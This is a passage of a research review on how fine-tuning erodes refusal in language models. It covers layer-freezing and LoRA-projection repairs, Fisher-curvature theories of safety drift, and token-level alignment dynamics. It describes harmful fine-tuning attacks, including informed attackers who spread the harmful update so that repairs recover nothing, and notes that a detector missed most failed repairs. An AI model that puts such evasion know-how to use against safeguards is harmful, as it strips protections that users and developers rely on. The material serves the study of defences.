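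Lee and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't require a list of neurons. They applied a singular value decomposition to the LoRA update, which had at most 16 directions per matrix in their main experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two largest directions held roughly 60% to 70% of the update's squared size. In four models briefly trained on harmful examples, removing the two largest directions restored refusal to between 76% and 100%, while removing two random directions never brought it above 26%. Removing random directions also takes away less of the update, so the comparison doesn't prove that direction matters more than size.

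Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after three epochs of LoRA training on only the attention matrices. Recovery fell to 74% when LoRA also changed the MLP matrices, and to 35% after eight epochs. An attacker who knew about the repair and spread the harmful change more evenly reduced recovery to zero.

The measured effect on the customer's task depends on the metric. In mixed datasets, removing just enough directions to restore refusal kept 98% of the improvement in the probability of reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of the model's own answers with the reference. A provider that checked only probabilities might return a model that was safe again but had lost much of the style or content the customer wanted.

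Another repair projects the fine-tuning update onto the directions that alignment training changed and discards the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues had instead removed the part along such directions, which also made the models safer. Perhaps both methods help partly because they make the harmful update smaller. Lee and colleagues tested this by shrinking the update to the size of the projected one without changing its direction. Against one ordinary harmful fine-tune, projection restored refusal rates to 88–96%, while shrinking restored them to 48–78%. Against two attacks designed to resist another repair, shrinking worked as well as projection.

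### Five checks

From these failures, Lee and colleagues derive five checks for any defence that relies on locating safety in a model:

1. Test it against an attacker who knows how it works. Both layer freezing and the removal of two directions ended with 0% refusal in such a test.
2. Report the range over which it works. Freezing protected Llama-3.1-8B against five harmful examples but not against 100.
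3. Test harmless requests too. One attempt to put the refusal direction back into Qwen restored refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. Compare it with a matched control, such as freezing the same number of layers elsewhere or shrinking an update by the same amount.
5. Give the defender a warning sign. A detector based on the shape of the update caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs, and ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary fine-tunes.

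SPA does well on the fourth check because its controls train the same share of weights. Qi, Wu and colleagues didn't test against an informed attacker or with harmful training data, and they report task accuracy but not refusals of harmless requests. The informed-attacker check matters less to a developer who worries only about accidental erosion, but the other four still matter.

### Why the trials disagree

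Differences in training data explain part of the conflict. SPA succeeded with mathematics, news and medical questions, while Lee and colleagues deliberately taught models to comply with harmful requests. Such training directly weakens refusal and can do so through any weights that are not frozen. Mathematics data does not train against refusal, so a model is less likely to learn compliance through other weights when the ones it would usually change are frozen.

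Benign data can't explain the failure in Wei and colleagues' trial, though. Their models trained on ordinary instructions and still answered most harmful requests. SPA may have faced an easier problem, since training a random 10% of the weights in its trial left the HarmBench ASR of Llama-3-8B at about 25%, whereas Wei and colleagues' ASR reached 94% without freezing. SPA also left only 10% of the weights free, while even the strictest freeze by Wei and colleagues left about a third free.

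The choice of score probably matters too. Wei and colleagues ranked weights by their importance for producing particular refusals, while Qi, Wu and colleagues ranked them by how much a change was expected to affect a judge's safety rating. SPA's selection rule fits its purpose unusually well because it trains the weights whose small changes should affect safety least, so safety should change little as long as the weight changes stay small. The evaluations also differ. Wei and colleagues used refusal matching, while SPA's trial used a GPT-4o judge that counts only full compliance. The same fine-tuned model could look much worse under refusal matching.

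The share of free weights doesn't by itself determine whether refusal survives, because with harmful data, training one layer of 32 was enough to break refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The most useful missing experiment would vary one factor at a time. Researchers could free 10% of a single model's weights, chosen by SPA's ranking, Wei and colleagues' ranking or at random, and fine-tune each version on mathematics, on Alpaca, and on both with a few harmful examples added. Scoring every answer with both refusal matching and a judge would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

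SPPFT needs a similar test on benign data, with an equally wide band of layers frozen elsewhere in the model. The trials should also compare these methods with the simple alternative of mixing refusals into the customer's data, at equal task accuracy. All of the trials measure responses to harmful requests, so none shows whether freezing a region computed from refusals also protects privacy, which can collapse while scores on malicious requests hardly change.

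## Mathematical accounts of why protection fails

The freezing trials show that protection can fail, but they don't explain why. Springer and colleagues argue mathematically that fine-tuning can start out away from the directions safety depends on and still curve into them. How far their explanation applies to real models depends on its assumptions.

### Fisher information and lost safety

Elastic weight consolidation gives each weight its own Fisher information. The full version is a matrix F that also covers combinations of weights. To compute it, a researcher lets the aligned model answer a harmful prompt, takes the gradient v of the answer's log-probability with respect to all the weights, and averages over many prompts and answers:

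F = average of v vᵀ

The eigenvectors of F are directions in the space of weights. Each has an eigenvalue, or curvature, which measures how strongly a small move along that direction changes the model's probabilities. For a change Δθ in the weights,

lost safety ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Lost safety is again the drop in the average log-probability of ideal responses. If the aligned model already gives exactly the ideal probabilities, this drop equals the KL divergence between the aligned model and the changed one. The divergence starts at zero and can't be negative, so its initial slope is zero, and for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Moving 0.1 along a direction with a curvature of 100 gives a loss of about 0.5, while the same move along a direction with a curvature of 0.01 gives about 0.00005.

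The formula is inaccurate for large weight changes, as also happens in elastic weight consolidation. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 99%. Lowering the weight that balances "I" and "Sure" by 6 raises the probability of "Sure" to 80%. The formula predicts a loss of 0.18, but the true loss is 1.55.

### Why a random update should be harmless

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and its safety depends on only 100 directions. Springer and colleagues prove that a random update puts, on average, this share of its squared length into the sensitive subspace:

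100 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000000125

The distance moved inside the subspace is the square root of this fraction, about 1/9,000 of the update's length. If the 100 directions are equally sensitive and the others don't matter, the update does one eighty-millionth as much damage as an equally long update that lies entirely inside the subspace.

Benign fine-tuning does more damage than that, possibly because the task's gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start. The distance moved inside the subspace then grows in proportion to training time t, and the loss grows with t². Springer and colleagues focus on the less obvious case, where the overlap starts near zero.

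### Three conditions and a fourth power

Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the start of fine-tuning, H the matrix of the task loss's second derivatives, and P the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. The theory needs three conditions:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. Initial orthogonality: Pg is close to zero, so the first update nearly misses the sensitive subspace.
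3. Curvature coupling: the length of F^½ P H g is at least γ, a positive number. Hg describes how the gradient turns as training follows it, so this condition means that training accelerates into the sensitive subspace.

A model with two weights, a and s, shows how they work together. Both start at zero. Safety depends only on s, with a curvature of 100, and the task loss is

task loss = −a − a × s

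At first, raising a lowers the task loss and changing s does nothing, because a is zero. Training therefore moves only a. Once a has grown, raising s lowers the task loss too, and training pushes s up at a speed equal to a. If a = t, then s is about t²/2, just as a falling stone covers a distance that grows with the square of time. The lost safety is ½ × 100 × s²:

| Training time t | a | s | Lost safety |
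|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Each doubling of training time multiplies s by four and the loss by sixteen. In the general case, the weights after time t are

θ(t) = θ(0) − t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms

The second condition nearly removes the t term from the drift in the sensitive subspace, and the third guarantees that the t² term is present. Squaring the drift gives a loss of about γ²t⁴/8. A developer who checked safety early in training would see almost no damage, but safety would then fail rapidly.

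### Constraints that apply at every step

Springer and colleagues' drift theorem describes unconstrained training that only starts out orthogonal to the sensitive subspace. It therefore doesn't cover most first-order defences, though the paper concludes that these defences, including null-space projections, are fundamentally insufficient. In the two-weight model, for example, blocking changes to s at every step keeps s at zero, and the model still learns the task through a.

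*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a constraint of this stronger kind. It computes a projection Π once, from a layer's inputs X on harmful prompts, so that ΠX is almost zero. Every update ΔW then becomes ΔWΠ, which leaves the layer's output on those inputs almost unchanged:

(W + ΔWΠ)X ≈ WX

If ΠX were exactly zero and the constraint covered every matrix that training could change, the model's response to the prompts in X would stay the same, regardless of how long training lasted or of any curvature in the task loss. The protection might still fail on prompts unlike those in X.

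A fixed constraint can also fail if the sensitive directions move during training. Suppose that safety in the two-weight model depends on s + a²/2 instead of s alone. At the start, s is still the only sensitive direction. If the developer freezes s and trains for a time of 0.4, the sum reaches 0.08 and the safety loss is 0.32, as in the table. To stay safe, the developer has to keep recomputing the sensitive direction and lower s a little as a rises.

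Recent methods, such as *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), do recompute it. SafeAnchor finds the leading Fisher directions among the LoRA weights, removes the part of each task gradient that lies along them, and updates the directions after each new subject. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. A combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA, to 52.1 with elastic weight consolidation and to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Average accuracy on the three subjects was 62.7 with ordinary LoRA and 61.4 with SafeAnchor. But SafeAnchor also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety prompts and retrains on safety examples when refusals drop, so the result can't be credited to the gradient projection alone.

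Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, estimated the directions in which small weight changes most improve a judge's safety rating. They found that during training these directions stay stable for several updates and then gradually change, so ASCENT re-estimates them at regular intervals. It guarantees only that, to first order and within those directions, its modified update is estimated to be no worse for safety than the unmodified one.

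### Gaps in the argument

The drift theorem is sound for gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The argument from drift to loss is weaker. In the proof, the guaranteed loss is a multiple of t⁴ minus an error that may be as large as a multiple of t³. When t is small, the error can exceed the first term (at t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times t⁴), and the bound can then fall below zero, where it no longer guarantees any loss.

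Because of this gap, all three conditions can hold without a fourth-power loss. For example, safety in the two-weight model could depend on s − a²/2. Ordinary training produces a = t and s = t²/2, so the two terms cancel and almost no safety is lost. The training path curves, but the safe region curves with it. Freezing s would reduce safety, because a²/2 would grow with nothing to offset it.

In an appendix, Springer and colleagues consider a subspace that moves. They require the coupling γ to be larger than ρ, a number that reflects how fast the subspace turns, but their own inequality requires γ to be more than twice ρ. They describe the movement as changing only constants and smaller terms, but its effect is of the same order as the drift, t², and can cancel it. Calling the loss of alignment structurally inevitable is therefore too strong. Four of the same researchers later made a more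 careful claim about defences. In an abstract that the site papers.cool lists under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) write that static first-order protection "can fail" under their conditions.

The assumption that the aligned model starts out optimal is unrealistic too. ASCENT lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of aligned models by up to 35.5% while teaching them new tasks, so those models had room to improve. If a model is not optimal, safety can rise or fall in direct proportion to a small weight change, and this effect appears before any fourth-power effect. Springer and colleagues make a weaker assumption, but it also rules out small changes that improve safety in proportion to their size.

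### What Springer and colleagues measured

The researchers test the first condition and the quadratic formula in their experiments. They don't measure γ, which they say would take too much computation, or check whether the loss grows with the fourth power of time.

The test for low-rank sensitivity used gradients computed on 100 safe answers, with each matrix's gradient compressed to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell steeply. Part of this fall is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The steep fall within those 100 is evidence of low-rank sensitivity, but the test did not include a comparison with ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their study of one-shot repair, where the gradient from a single refusal overlapped by more than 0.8 with the average gradient from a batch of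 safety examples.

Next, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A judge rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
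| 100 school mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to resemble harmful data | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

They state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama ended at 1.10, just below the starting score.

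The overlap score for each model is the quadratic formula, without the ½, applied to the actual weight change. With full fine-tuning, the score was high for harmful data and bad advice and much lower for the three benign datasets. It did not identify the selected Alpaca examples as harmful, although they raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. School mathematics counts as benign but raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

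The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so it may partly measure how far the weights moved rather than the direction they moved in. Comparing updates of equal size would separate the two. Computing the score requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer can do it before testing the model's answers but only after fine-tuning.

Attack success rates (ASRs) are a poor way to detect the fourth power because a smooth drift can produce a sudden failure. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws on earlier work that found "safety basins", regions around the aligned weights where a model stays safe until it crosses a sharp edge. If the two-weight model began to comply once s passed 0.05, it would look safe at time 0.2 and unsafe at time 0.4. Measuring ASR after more fine-tuning examples would not help much either. In Guo and colleagues' experiments,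 the DPO-aligned copy had an ASR of 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and 67.9% after 5,000, so nearly all of the rise came within the first 100. A proper test would track the KL divergence on harmful prompts from one update to the next.

### Curvature before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured the curvature using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 100 science questions paired with correct answers. In the baseline model, before extra safety training, the top direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for safety and 27.1% for science. In the next-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. They estimated that 8 directions matter for safety and 11 for science.

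This supports the idea of low-rank sensitivity, and unlike Springer and colleagues' test, it includes a comparison. The difference may still come from the wording of the responses. Refusals tend to open in the same few ways, so their gradients point in similar directions, whereas answers to science questions vary.

Extra safety training then lowered the top safety curvature by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it again in one place, the last layer's second MLP matrix, which writes to the residual stream. The safety curvature grew 11.2-fold there, while the curvature for science grew 1.2-fold. In the middle layers, the safety curvature kept falling.

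The flattening seems to conflict with the theory that an aligned model is fragile because its sensitive directions are sharply curved. By the quadratic formula, a hundredfold drop in curvature should make the same small move a hundred times less damaging, yet these models collapsed after 25 updates. The two findings can be reconciled if the updates were too large for the formula to apply, or if curvature rose as the weights moved, as it does for the weight that balances "I" and "Sure". In either case, the curvature of the aligned model would poorly predict how much fine-tuning it can withstand.

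The 11.2-fold rise doesn't measure curvature coupling either, because coupling depends on the curvature of the task loss and Guo and colleagues measured the curvature of safety. Their estimate also uses fixed refusals instead of the model's own answers, which makes it sensitive to how probable those refusals are. In the example with "I" and "Sure", suppose the probability of "I" falls from 99% to 20%. The true Fisher information, p(1 − p), rises 16-fold, while the estimate from a fixed target, (1 − p)², rises 6,400-fold. So the sharpening may partly result from lost refusal. The earlier flattening may partly result from the model having learned those refusals, since the prompts came from its safety training set. Neither effect readily explains why curvature rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones. That pattern agrees with Guo and colleagues' patching results, which also pointed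 to the last layer but couldn't show where the damage began.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning preserves the geometric structure of a model's loss landscape for harmful content. Both findings could be right if the landscape keeps its overall shape but becomes sharper in one layer.

Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce sharpness during fine-tuning with adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which favours solutions where small weight changes barely affect the task loss. These are the resulting ASRs for the two models without extra safety training:

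| Model and training | 100 Alpaca examples | 5,000 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% |

This is relevant to the third condition because ASAM acts on the curvature of the task. ASAM helped at first, especially in Qwen, but hardly at all after 5,000 examples. The runs also used different batch sizes, so sharpness may not be the only cause of the early difference.

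### Which answers erode first

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analyse the model's words instead of directions among its weights. At each point in an answer, let π⁺ be the probability that the finished answer will be aligned, and let π⁻ = 1 − π⁺. For a small training step of size η, they derive

change in alignment ≈ η × average of π⁺ π⁻ × (rebound + driving force)

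The average is over prompts and answers, with contributions summed across all positions in each answer. The driving force is the pull of the new training data towards or away from aligned answers. The rebound is a pull away from the model's current state, whether safe or unsafe.

The factor π⁺π⁻ is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. If, before writing anything, a model has a 90% chance of refusing, the factor is 0.09. If that chance rises to 99.9% once the model has written "I cannot", the factor falls to about 0.001. On average, the factor cannot grow as the answer goes on, which fits the evidence that the first few tokens matter most. The factor is zero for a perfectly aligned model, so safety has no first-order change, as Springer and colleagues assume. For any other model it is above zero, which makes a first-order loss possible.

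The rebound depends on how varied the refusals are, and stock refusals should erode faster than varied ones. In the simplest version of the formula, the rebound's pull away from safety is π⁺ times the sum of the squared probabilities of the next word in aligned answers. This sum is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 0.1 if ten first words are equally common.

Huang, Chen and Dong tested this on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained the models to refuse using four datasets, which ranged from a single fixed template to refusals in many styles. When they then trained the models on unsafe answers or on Alpaca, the models trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster, even when compared at equal safety rates. Developers may therefore get some protection by varying the refusals in safety training, without locating the safety-critical parts of the network.

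A second experiment helps answer whether anything from safety training survives once refusal is gone, which the ten-example recoveries left open. The researchers trained models on safe answers for different lengths of time, trained them on unsafe data until their safety scores were back near the original level, and then trained them on safe answers again. Models with longer initial safety training recovered faster, although all of them restarted from about the same score, so something had survived that the score didn't measure. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews, so the effect isn't specific to safety.

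The formula assumes that training on one example affects other answers in roughly the same relative pattern throughout fine-tuning. The two forces also require too much computation to calculate in a large model, so the experiments check only whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. They don't show which weights hold the surviving trace, so a developer who wanted to protect it would still have to find those weights.
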